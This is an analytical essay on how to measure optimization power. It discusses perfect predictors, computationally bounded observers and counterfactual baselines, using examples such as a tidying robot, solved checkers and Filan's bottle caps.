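Gases and ice cubes are the easier cases. When another reader proposed that nature optimizes for entropy, citing gas that expands into a vacuum, someone replied that an optimizer has to hit a narrow target and this one is enormous. An observer who is 99.9999% sure that the gas will end up in a class containing 99.9999% of all possible states knows almost nothing about its final state. If we count the states as equally likely and rank that class at the top, landing in its lowest-ranked state scores about 0.0000014 bits of optimization. *Do-Divergence*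 covers the opposite case, Maxwell's demon, which is an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a tiny door between two halves of a container until all the gas is on one side. Without the demon, the chance that all n molecules are on that side is 1 in 2ⁿ. The demon can sort them all only if its door movements share at least n bits of information with the molecules' states.

Pinball is harder to dismiss, because the hole takes up only a small part of the table. Another commenter found a better way to distinguish it from chess. If you know the odds for every bounce, you can prove that the ball will reach the bottom without knowing anything else about the machine. But you can't work out who will win a chess game from the odds you would give for each of Kasparov's moves, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

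Suppose a ball rolls down a sloping board and hits ten pegs in turn, going left or right at each with equal chances. An observer can't predict any bounce better than a coin toss, but she is sure the ball will land in the tray at the bottom, because all 1,024 possible paths end there. She is just as sure if she multiplies the odds as though the bounces were independent of everything else, so the gap that came to 15.85 bits for the drive is 0 bits here. The outcome is predictable because the board's slope brings the ball to the tray from every starting point (such a set of starting points is part of what mathematicians call an attractor basin).

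The same division appears in a theorem that Touchette and Lloyd (2004) prove in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They ask how much a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, or in other words how far it can narrow down where the system might end up. Their upper limit has two parts:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

ΔH is the reduction the controller achieves, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction available to any controller that acts without observing the system, and I(X;A) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action A. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the last two quantities with two ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs block sound without measuring it. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy that cancels it, so their output shares a lot of information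 with the noise. The friend resembles the headphones, while the peg board resembles the earplugs, because the ball's final position is far easier to predict than its starting point even though nothing has observed the ball.

The commenter's test is a good one for people, but it depends on the odds a person assigns. An observer who knew the true odds of each of Kasparov's moves in every position could calculate his results without considering what he wants. The perfect predictor is such an observer, and all its odds are 0 or 1. The separate odds are therefore enough for it to predict Kasparov's results, just as they are for the ball.

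In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that it is worth describing a system as optimizing when we can disturb it so much that we can no longer predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He contrasts this with a coin that always lands heads, where saying that the coin "wants" to land heads predicts nothing more than "it always lands heads" does. If a road is closed, the passenger doesn't know which detour the friend will take, but she still expects to reach the airport. In chess, the opponent's moves are the disturbances. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that steers the game towards checkmate whatever clever moves a human makes.

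A pinball meets this condition if the disturbance is mild enough. If someone nudges the table, you can no longer predict the next few bounces, but the ball still drops into the hole. Yudkowsky rules out this case by also requiring that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. The pinball fails this requirement because the odds of the separate bounces provide such a description. He acknowledges that both requirements concern what we know more than how the system physically works. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and would never need to mention the person's goals.

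A stronger disturbance distinguishes the pinball from the friend driving to the airport without relying on anyone's ignorance. In a reply about pinball, one commenter imagined raising the hole or putting a barrier around it, which would make the ball come to rest somewhere else. Another commenter observed that water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent on the other side. The friend does the equivalent of climbing that rise whenever he drives away from the airport to get onto the motorway.

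In *The Principles of Psychology*, completed in 1890, William James (1918) treats reaching the same end by different means as the mark of a mind. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around the edge. Romeo heads just as directly for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although a slight detour would free them. A frog in the same position swims back down, explores, and comes up outside the rim. With intelligent agents, James writes, "altering the conditions changes the activity displayed, but not the end reached". This criterion does not depend on what an observer can predict. A perfect predictor could calculate the paths of both the frog and the bubbles in advance, with and without the jar, and would still find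 that only the frog reaches the surface in both cases.

The physiologists James discusses had already used the idea in experiments. When they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. If they then amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that mere machinery would not do this, since an empty barrel in a shotgun doesn't make the other barrel fire. James declines to say whether they were right about the frog. Their inference to purpose is doubtful, because an engineer could build a machine whose second arm moves whenever the first fails. That doubt hardly matters for optimization in the wide sense, because such a machine, like a thermostat, would still adapt its movements to reach a result.

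James overstates when he says that the lover's path "may be modified indefinitely". Romeo can climb a wall, but he can't cross an ocean in an afternoon. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees despite frost or crowds of visitors, but if somebody puts a lamp under its sensor, it leaves the room cold.

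## What kind of knowledge makes optimization disappear, and could anyone have it?

A perfect predictor knows the present state of the world, how everything in it works, and the goal of every optimizer. It also has unlimited computing power to work out what follows. Ordinary observers have only some of this. A mechanic may understand a car's engine without knowing where the driver wants to go, and a beginner at chess can see the whole board without finding the best move. Any of these four advantages can help lower an observer's all-in score, but most of them don't lower it by themselves.

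### State, mechanism and goal

The drive to the airport shows how they combine. Take the ten junctions and 59,049 equally likely routes again. Compare the friend, who this time always finds the way, with the car that replays a fixed list of turns. The list happens to be right for this city, so both cars arrive. The relevant state is the layout of the streets, and the mechanism is whatever determines the car's turns. The passenger's score for an arrival, in bits, depends on which of these she knows:

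| What the passenger knows | Friend | Replaying car |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the streets nor the mechanism | 15.85 | 15.85 |
| The streets only | 15.85 | 15.85 |
| The mechanism only | 0 | 15.85 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

To lower the score, a passenger needs both a map, which shows the right route, and the replaying car's list, which shows the route it will take. With only one of them, she still gives the car one chance in 59,049 of taking the right route, but with both, the score drops to 0. The friend's method works in any layout, so someone who understands it can expect him to arrive even if she knows none of the streets. The all-in score therefore disappears more easily for the friend than for a car that got lucky, which is awkward for a measure of optimization.

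Knowing the driver's goal makes his arrival predictable only when combined with knowledge of his skill. A passenger who is sure the driver wants to reach the airport, but thinks he is lost and guessing, still assigns 15.85 bits to his arrival. So does a passenger who knows the driver is a superb navigator but thinks he is equally likely to be heading for the end of any of the 59,049 routes. A passenger who knows both the goal and the skill expects him to arrive. Together, goal and skill summarize the mechanism well enough for this purpose, though a predictor that could simulate the driver's brain would not need the summary.

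An observer often has to infer the goal from the behaviour she is scoring. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how anyone could tell that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that the hypothesis of a mind has to shorten the total description of events, including the description of what the mind wants. Naming one string out of 2³⁰ takes 30 bits. A mind that always gets its string would make the result certain, which saves 30 bits, so after a single run the total description is no shorter. If the same string comes up again, the hypothesis saves another 30 bits, because the goal has already been described. A goal inferred from one result can therefore make later results less surprising, but not that result itself.

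### Having all the facts but not the answer

So far the passenger has drawn every conclusion that her information supports. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, David Wolpert (2017) explains why standard models of knowledge imply this. They represent what a person knows by the set of possible worlds she has not ruled out, and she knows whatever is true in all of them. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so anyone who knows A also knows B. This makes her logically omniscient. Wolpert's example is a person who hears the product of two huge prime numbers. The product has only one prime factorization, so on this model she already knows the two primes, even without a computer. He rightly calls this absurd.

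Games like checkers and chess isolate the role of computing power because they have no dice or hidden cards, so the rules and the board determine the best move. Even though the rules of checkers were known from the start, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, needed dozens of computers and 18 years to establish that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. *Checkers Is Solved*, the 2007 paper on the proof, presents it as an extension of "brute-force" search, which can produce strong play with very little game-specific knowledge.

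Suppose an observer has the complete code of a checkers program and can see the board, but doesn't know how well the program plays. The program has eight legal moves, and only one avoids a loss. If she has no time to calculate, each move seems equally likely to be the program's choice and equally likely to be the saving one, so the program scores 3 bits for finding the saving move. If she only runs the code, she learns which move is coming but not whether it avoids the loss, so the score stays at 3 bits. It also stays at 3 bits if she only searches the game, because she finds the saving move without learning whether the program will play it. If she does both and the moves match, the score falls to 0, even though she could have worked all of this out from the code and the board she had at the start.

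These are the same combinations as in the table for the replaying car, with calculations in place of the map and the list. The friend's counterpart here is someone who trusts a proof that the program never makes a mistake, so she can expect the saving move without doing either calculation.

### Checkers, Deep Blue and what impresses people

The 2008 argument over solved checkers began when a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared an optimizer that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If the landscapes are the same size and the two peaks are equally rare, both optimizers score the same, although the second seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on who is searching. A problem that one mind solves with a short program will stump another, and even chess might seem pointless to a mind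 far beyond ours.

He made his remark about solved checkers in that context, as a reason not to measure optimization by effort. Another reader thought a deterministic program could still be an optimizer, such as one that searches for the shortest path through a maze. You can predict where it will end up more easily than which way it will turn at a given junction, which isn't always true of a stone rolling down a hill. Someone else asked where to draw the line, between flowing water and firing neurons, for calling a process simple and deterministic, since a smart enough mind would find people fairly simple too.

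Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against effort, but it also counts against the all-in score. An observer who has the solution to checkers, and knows that the program uses it, gives perfect play 0 bits. Yudkowsky called the solver the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers, but that claim requires comparing its results with those of something that lacks the solution, such as a player who picks legal moves at random.

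He does this by separating optimization power from impressiveness. Obvious solutions don't impress people, but optimization power is measured by comparing every solution with the output of "a random noise generator". In 2008 he thought this helped explain why so many people said artificial intelligence had made no progress. The programs of the time did worse than solutions people found obvious, so they looked stupid rather than weak.

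His contrast between Deep Blue and its programmers can be put into numbers. Suppose an opponent is so strong that a player choosing moves at random would win one game in 1,024. With random play as the baseline, each win scores 10 bits and a run of 100 wins scores 1,000. Now take an onlooker who starts out thinking there is one chance in a million that somebody has written a program that always beats this opponent. Her probabilities have to satisfy:

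P(100 wins) ≥ P(such a program exists) × P(100 wins, given the program) = 1/1,000,000

So the whole run can score at most about 20 bits for her, and a thousand wins would have the same limit, because further wins hardly surprise her once she has accepted that the program exists. Like Deep Blue's programmers, she sees writing the program as the single feat. With all-in beliefs as the baseline, the formula comes closer to measuring what impresses an informed onlooker than what the machine achieves in each game.

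### Information for observers with limited computing power

Information theory has the same difficulty with computation, and researchers there have worked out a response in more detail. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages are useless to an analyst who can't break the code, but by Claude Shannon's standard definitions they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would be enough to decrypt them.

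The authors therefore add to the definition a set V of the prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Let Y be what she wants to predict, such as the enemy's target, and X what she has seen. Each method f in V turns an observation x into probabilities for the possible values of Y. Her remaining uncertainty is the average surprisal she gets with the best method available to her, and the usable information is how much seeing X reduces that uncertainty:

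H_V(Y|X) = lowest value, over all f in V, of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose the enemy will attack one of eight equally likely ports, and a coded message names the port. Before the analyst sees the message, her uncertainty is 3 bits. If no method in V can break the code, her uncertainty is still 3 bits afterwards, so the message contains 0 bits of usable information for her. Once a colleague has decrypted it, the message contains 3 bits of usable information. Processing a message can therefore add usable information, although in Shannon's theory it can never add information about anything outside the message.

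When V contains every possible method, the definitions reduce to Shannon's. Xu and colleagues also show that adding methods to V never increases the uncertainty H_V. Laplace's intelligence is the extreme case, with every method in V and the whole state of the world in X. In a deterministic world, that leaves no uncertainty about anything. An observer can approach this extreme through more evidence or more computing power, and may have plenty of one but little of the other.

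*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the framework, describing usable information as an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's. It also defines a version for single cases, which is negative when the observer would have predicted better by ignoring what she saw. This happens to the sharp-eyed robot from the coin-flipping example when it expects tails and the coin lands heads. The robot's surprisal is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ordinary onlooker, so what it saw was worth −2.3 bits.

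Limited observers may also need to learn things that an unlimited one can do without. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what such an observer can learn from what will always look random to her. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P* with the smallest total of two quantities:

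length of P in bits + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second quantity, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the unpredictability that remains. The sum of the two never rises when the time limit is extended.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits that look random. For an observer with unlimited computing power, a million binary digits made from a 256-bit seed contain only 256 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues show that for an observer limited to practical amounts of computing, the same string has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, a conjecture that much of modern cryptography also relies on.

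Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, is the opposite case. An unlimited observer can run the rule for as many steps as she likes. A limited observer does better by learning about the objects that appear on the grid, such as gliders, small patterns that travel across it, and tracking their speeds and collisions. This takes a longer program than the rule itself.

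An experiment tested the idea on simpler systems, each a single row of 64 cells. Language models were trained to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules. They quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output they couldn't distinguish from random. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, because there was a lot of structure to learn. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with unlimited computing power could run any of them.

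Goals may help a chess spectator the way gliders help someone watching the Game of Life. If she can't search the game herself, "Kasparov is trying to win, and he's very good at it" is a short description that makes the result much easier to predict. But high epiplexity doesn't indicate an optimizer, since rule 54 has plenty of structure but no goal. Neither theory includes an ordering of outcomes. They explain how computing power can reduce an observer's surprise, but not which of her surprises indicate optimization.

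Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, has drawn a similar conclusion about agents. Replying to Demski's description of observers who range from knowing less than an agent to predicting it completely, she mentioned a definition of agency that depends on how scarce computing power is. Under that definition, the same system can look like an agent when computing power is scarce but not when it is plentiful. Laplace's intelligence is then an observer with unlimited computing power. Kosoy was describing how systems appear from different perspectives, so saying how much agency a checkers program really has would still require a reason to choose one level of scarcity over another.

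### Limits on predictors inside the world

Computation always takes resources, and there may be deeper reasons why a perfect predictor could not exist. Wolpert derived one of them from logic alone in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He describes any device that observes, predicts or remembers by two functions of the complete history of the world, u. X(u) gives the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) gives its answer, yes or no. Both depend on u because the device is part of the world it is answering questions about. The device can infer a variable if, for each value the variable might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the variable have this value?"

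No device can infer everything. For example, a device asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" will be wrong whether it answers yes or no.

Wolpert gives a version about the future that looks less like a trick with self-reference. Suppose Laplace has to answer a yes-or-no question at 11 o'clock. Each possible history in which he answers yes leads to some state of the world at noon, and the question is whether the actual noon state will be outside this set of states. If he answers yes, the noon state will be in the set, and if he answers no, it will be outside, so he is wrong either way (assuming deterministic laws, under which two different histories never lead to the same state). Computing faster would not help him, and neither would being given the correct answer in advance. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, so it would hold in the clockwork universe that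 Laplace had in mind.

A second predictor could handle the questions the first gets wrong, but the two together, along with anyone who chooses between them, make up a larger device with its own blind spot. Wolpert also proves that two devices can't each infer the other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. If both were right, Bob's answer would have to be the same as Alice's and also the opposite of it.

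These results refute line 3 of the objection if the perfect predictor has to be a physical thing inside the world that can answer every question about it. They do much less to refute the objection as a whole. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people want to know about particular things, not everything. He proves that for any single variable there is some device that can infer it. But his definition of inference counts a device that is right by accident, and his proof doesn't show that anyone could build one. Still, his theorems don't rule out a predictor that knows whether a garden will be full of beans in July.

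The objection needs only one such case. As stated, it uses a single predictor that gives 0 bits to everything, but it could use a different well-informed observer for each outcome. If the amount of optimization is the same whoever measures it, and somebody could have been certain of the beans, then the beans contain no optimization, which contradicts line 7. Also, Wolpert's argument applies only to devices that are part of the world, and Laplace's intelligence could be an imaginary observer outside it whose answers don't affect anything.

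### Chance, and the last fraction of a bit

Physical indeterminism limits the outside observer as well. On a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, the present state of the world and its laws fix only the chances of some future events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Someone who knew that state and those laws completely would then still be uncertain about those events, and would give many outcomes a score above 0.

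However, those scores would measure luck rather than optimization. Suppose that, given all the facts, a skilled gardener has a 99% chance of getting her beans and a careless one has a 50% chance. If both succeed, the best-informed observer gives the skilled gardener 0.014 bits and the careless one 1 bit. She also gives 1 bit to a coin toss decided by a radioactive atom if the coin lands the way she prefers. The 1.44-bit limit on a calibrated observer's average still applies, because its derivation does not assume a deterministic world.

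Even a real limit on certainty would make little difference, because the score is already low for observers who know much less. As the passenger learns about her friend, her score for an arrival falls:

| Her confidence that he will arrive | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 59,049 | 15.85 |
| 1 in 243 | 7.92 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0 |

Once she thinks he is as likely to arrive as not, nearly 15 of the 15.85 bits are gone. A proof that nobody could ever be completely certain would preserve only the difference between the last two rows.

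A defender of the all-in score might accept this and say that the true amount of optimization is the number the best-informed observer who could exist would calculate. That would give everyone the same number, but the best possible observer would still find skilled gardeners less surprising than careless ones. If the defender instead uses the best observer who exists at present, the amount of optimization in a finished game changes whenever somebody builds a better computer. A perfect game of checkers from 1950 would have lost some of its optimization in 2007, when Schaeffer's team finished solving the game with computers.

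## Does comparing with a world without the optimizer answer the objection?

The most direct reply to the objection is that P was never supposed to contain everything the observer believes. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as the surprise she would feel if no optimization processes were around, and Altair gave Baker the same answer. On this reading, solving checkers in 2007 doesn't lower the score of a perfect game played in 1950, because it doesn't change the baseline, which is what would have happened without a competent player.

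Taken literally, though, the condition removes too much. Without any optimization processes, a messy living room would have no owner, furniture or walls. Matt MacDermott suggested to Baker a more workable version that removes a single optimizer and leaves everything else in place.

### The tidying robot

In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott imagines that he has built a robot to tidy a room and wants to measure its optimization power. The room can end up tidy or untidy, and tidy ranks higher. For the baseline, he uses his beliefs about how tidy the room will be if he doesn't put the robot in it. He is nearly certain that it would be untidy, and gives it only one chance in 2,048 of being tidy. He then puts the robot in, and it tidies the room:

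OP(tidy) = −log₂ (1/2,048) = 11 bits

None of the 11 bits comes from doubt about the robot. MacDermott could have tested it a thousand times and be sure that it will succeed, and the score would be the same. With his all-in beliefs as the baseline, that certainty would give 0 bits. What he knows about the room still matters, but more confidence in the mess now gives a higher score:

| Chance that the room would be tidy without the robot | Score for a tidy room, in bits |
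|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/32 | 5 |
| 1/2,048 | 11 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 |
| 0 | infinite |

Learning more can also lower the score. If MacDermott hears that a cleaner is coming that afternoon, he moves towards the top of the table. But on average, the score rises as he learns more about the room without the robot. Suppose a neighbour sometimes drops in and tidies up, with a chance of 1/4 on half of all days and 1/16 on the other half. Somebody who can't tell the two kinds of day apart puts the chance at 5/32, so the robot's tidy room scores 2.68 bits. For somebody who can, it scores 2 bits on half the days and 4 on the rest, an average of 3. By contrast, better information never raises the average of the all-in score.

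The same reply appears under *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a post about whether Elon Musk can count as a powerful optimizer if a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX. The reply is that such a predictor can foresee what an optimizer will achieve, but the optimizer still has to exist and act for it to happen.

### Zero or infinity

The reply has a problem in the last row of the table. MacDermott says that we have to avoid probabilities of 0, which is standard advice for anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. An ordinary observer can follow it honestly because she is never quite certain, but a perfect predictor can't, at least if the laws of nature are deterministic, because it knows exactly how the room would end up without the robot.

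Let d be the outcome without the robot and x the outcome with it. The predictor's baseline gives d a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. The set of outcomes at least as good as x either includes d or it doesn't:

- If d is at least as good as x, OP(x) = −log₂ 1 = 0.
- If x is better than d, OP(x) = −log₂ 0 = ∞.

So the robot scores 0 if it leaves the room no better than it would have been, and infinitely many bits if it makes any improvement. To see how much information this loses, suppose eleven things are on the floor, and the room ranks higher the more of them end up in their places. An ordinary observer thinks that, without the robot, there is a 1/2 chance that someone would put away at least one, a 1/4 chance of at least two, and so on down to 1/2,048 for all eleven. The predictor knows that the owner would put away exactly two.

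| Things put away with the robot in the room | Ordinary observer's score | Perfect predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | infinite |
| 11 | 11 | infinite |

The predictor gives the same infinite score to a robot that puts away one extra sock as to a robot that clears the floor. Altair's relative optimization doesn't help, because the difference between putting away three things and putting away eleven is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

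This still answers Baker's claim that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. With this baseline, the predictor detects every robot that improves on what would have happened, so line 4 of the objection, that a perfect predictor finds 0 bits in everything, is false. But the predictor learns only whether a robot optimizes, and the formula was meant to measure how much.

Altair accepts an infinite score in at least one case. In a comment on his *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a reader asked about events that have probability 0 but still happen, such as drawing one particular real number between 0 and 1. Altair replied that the formula handles nearly all of them, because it uses the probability of a whole range of outcomes. If smaller numbers rank higher, only a draw of exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits, and he thinks it should, since it would be infinitely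 surprising. An infinite score seems right for a single point on a line but is much harder to accept for a sock.

A minimum probability would make the scores finite. If the predictor had to give every outcome a probability of at least 1/2,048, putting away three things would score 7.8 bits and putting away all eleven would score 11. But these scores depend on the minimum and on the list of outcomes, and a minimum of 1/1,048,576 would add 9 bits to each. Physical chance may also make the robot's score finite. If random events in the owner's brain affect whether she feels like tidying, even the predictor is unsure what she would have done. In a deterministic world, though, the same robot doing the same work would again score zero or infinity.

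A finite score needs a spread of cases, and knowing everything about one room doesn't provide it. The drive to the airport had the same problem, since the predictor could list what the friend would do in each of the 59,049 layouts but needed somebody to weight them. Demski (2019) draws a related contrast in *Selection vs Control*. He thinks we can measure a process fairly objectively if it selects among many candidates. A controller, like the robot in its room, follows only one path. The target it hits is small only compared with things that didn't happen, and Demski notes that this brings in "all the technical problems of evaluating counterfactuals".

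### Replacing the counterfactual with an experiment

Another participant in the thread with Baker and MacDermott doubted that the robot example avoids depending on beliefs. If you don't know whether someone will say yes or no, hearing "yes" rules out one possibility and gives you 1 bit of information. The participant therefore saw no difference between resolving uncertainty and comparing the world with a counterfactual. Someone with all the information knows that the robot cleans the room, so for her there is no relevant possibility in which it doesn't. The baseline consists of counterfactuals, which "live in the mind".

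MacDermott answered that his formula doesn't give 0 as uncertainty disappears. The objection might instead be that it makes no sense to imagine the world being different once you are sure what it is like. He pointed out that this would count against using counterfactuals to define anything, and he wasn't convinced. He has a good case, since an engineer who is certain that a bridge will stand can still calculate the load that would bring it down.

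For anyone who still objects, MacDermott offered to replace the imagined comparison with a controlled experiment. The experimenter sets up the messy room, puts the robot in and records what happens, then sets up the room in the same way and records what happens without the robot. People with different expectations could agree on the results, just as they can on the length of a table.

Two runs are not enough to get 11 bits, however. If the room without the robot ends up untidy, the frequency of tidy rooms is 0 out of 1, and the formula gives infinity again. To get a frequency of 1/2,048, an experimenter has to run the room without the robot 2,048 times and find it tidy once. If she sets it up identically each time, down to the last atom, deterministic laws will produce the same result every time, so something has to vary from run to run.

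In a real experiment, many conditions vary between runs. Visitors come by on some days, and the owner is more tired on others. The experimenter can't control all this, so the spread in her results reflects the limits of her control, much as the spread in a person's beliefs reflects the limits of that person's knowledge. An experimenter who could hold everything fixed would again get a result of zero or infinity.

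She could instead vary the conditions deliberately, but then the score depends on which ones she chooses. Suppose a cleaner tidies the room every Friday and nobody else ever does. If the runs are spread evenly over the week, the room is tidy in 1/7 of them, and the robot's tidy room scores 2.81 bits. If they are all on weekdays, it scores 2.32 bits. If they are all on Tuesdays, the room is never tidy without the robot, so the score is infinite. All three designs are fair readings of "the same room without the robot", including the last, because the robot did its work on a Tuesday. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

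The number of runs also affects the result. If 2,048 varied runs all end in a mess, then by a common statistical rule of thumb the chance of a tidy room is below 3 in 2,048, with 95% confidence, so the robot scores at least 9.4 bits. If the experimenter doubles the number of runs and still never gets a tidy room, this lower limit rises by one bit, even though the robot is no better than before.

Anyone who follows the same experimental protocol should get about the same score, which largely preserves line 5, the premise that the amount is the same whoever measures it. But "the amount" now means the amount relative to a protocol, and different protocols give different amounts.

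### What removing a thing reveals

Both the thought experiment and the real one require someone to decide what leaving the robot out involves. MacDermott might never have built it, which would have given him more time to tidy, or it might be standing in the corner switched off, adding to the clutter. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* illustrates the difficulty with the question of what would have happened if there had been no storm in Texas today. An ancient Greek imagines that Zeus was less angry. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days ago also has to imagine different recent weather in the neighbouring states. A superintelligence can only reply that there had to be a storm.

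A commenter answered that "what if" questions ask us to go back only as far as we normally would. This is a good account of how people understand such questions, but it doesn't help a perfect predictor, which normally takes every cause into account. Under deterministic laws, the predictor can't imagine this afternoon without the robot unless it also changes the whole past or suspends the laws for a moment.

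Even when everyone agrees on what to remove, the comparison can count something as an optimizer when it isn't one. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be with the system missing or behaving at random. A lid keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no lid does, but it is only a rigid object. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the lid, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". His other example is his liver, which has no such simple description. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so his bank balance is much higher with it, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

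One reader suggested that the lid and the liver are at least downstream from optimizers, namely the lid's designer and natural selection. Filan replied that, by the same reasoning, natural selection or the earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, and his liver would be downstream from an optimizer of his income. He thought neither conclusion was right. The same problem arises more simply with the tidying robot, because if the room would be just as untidy without the robot's battery, the battery also scores 11 bits.

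Some people accept results like these. One reply to *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* is that an asteroid does perform optimization, because the collision would not have happened without it. Another is that credit doesn't have to add up to 100%, since each link in a ten-link chain is fully responsible for the chain holding. Accepting these results is coherent, but it turns the score into a measure of how much an outcome depends on a thing, whether or not the thing is optimizing.

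In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan found that the comparison can also miss a real optimizer. In his example, he is playing Go, thinking hard and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Without Filan, his side would be even more likely to win, but he is plainly not optimizing to lose. If Shin would win 999 games in 1,000 from that position, Filan's own victory scores only 0.0014 bits.

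A commenter replied that if Filan only wanted his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming, but that Filan might really have wanted to win by himself. In that case, a victory by Shin would not count as a success, so Filan's score would be high. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, so he has no reason to prefer one kind of victory over the other. The commenter concedes that it is hard to handle mistaken agents this way.

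### Forgetting the optimizer

MacDermott can describe the room without the robot because he already knows what and where the robot is. Demski's doubts about removing an optimizer from one's beliefs apply most strongly when nobody has identified the optimizer in advance. Suppose an observer believes there is a robot in the room, its charger is warm, and the room will be tidy by six. If she drops only her belief in the robot, she still expects a tidy room, so the score is 0. She has to drop everything she believes because of the robot, while keeping what she believes for other reasons, such as the cleaner's visit on Friday.

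Demski argues that you have to be able to identify an agent's boundary before you can selectively forget the agent. If so, you could use the score to check agents that somebody had already found, but not to find them.

This hardly matters for a robot that came out of a box. It matters more for Yudkowsky's claim that high scores are evidence of optimizers, because that claim is most useful when nobody has noticed the optimizer yet. It also matters for optimizers without clear boundaries, such as the economy and the history of science that produced a nuclear power plant.

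For the drive to the airport, multiplying the probabilities of the turns and the layouts gave a baseline without anyone having to imagine the friend gone. But someone still has to choose which two things to treat as independent. The result is also the same whether the observer imagines scrambling the friend's turns or the city's streets, so she can't tell from the 15.85 bits that the friend is the one optimizing.

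Altair answered Demski with two everyday examples. In one, someone climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. She realizes at once that this can't be random and that an optimization process she hadn't accounted for must be responsible. She doesn't have to forget the builders, because her beliefs never included them.

Altair is right that the score works well here, but its baseline is the walker's all-things-considered beliefs, and the high score shows that they were wrong. If she gave the houses one chance in a million, they score about 20 bits. For a second walker, whose map shows the estate, they score about 0 bits. Once the first walker has seen the houses, they still score 20 bits only if she keeps using the beliefs she held at the bottom of the hill.

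Altair's other example is a friend whose competence he admires. He imagines what a typical person would do in her situation and measures the difference. He can see why drawing a boundary around a known optimizer and imagining the world without it might look arbitrary, but he doesn't find it very strange, because people can do it and get meaningful results.

Replacing the optimizer with someone else has an advantage over simply removing it, because even a perfect predictor can then give the optimizer a finite score. Suppose the friend persuades a difficult landlord to return a deposit. The predictor can work out how each of the 6,400 people in the friend's town would have done in her place. If 100 of them would have done at least as well, she scores 6 bits, and this score doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. If she were compared with lawyers instead, a quarter might have done at least as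 well, which would give her only 2 bits. The spread of cases comes from a population that someone has to choose.

Demski agreed that people can often perform this kind of operation, but he doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical notion behind it, especially one that doesn't rely on some other way of detecting agents. Altair's example doesn't resolve that doubt, because replacing the friend with a typical person requires first knowing which part of the world is the friend.

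### Choosing the default

In Altair's account, the baseline depends a good deal on who is measuring. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he considers the view that whatever happened had probability 1 and so involved no optimization. He replies that nobody who sees a coin land heads concludes that she was infinitely wrong to give heads a 50% chance beforehand. That reply works for ordinary people, but a perfect predictor would have given heads a probability of 1 before the toss.

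He then imagines sending simple probes to a foggy planet, where they roll away from their landing sites and gather at the bottoms of craters. Anyone who knows about the craters would expect this. It is remarkable only in comparison with other landscapes the probes could have landed on. Altair explains that he added the fog to hide the surface.

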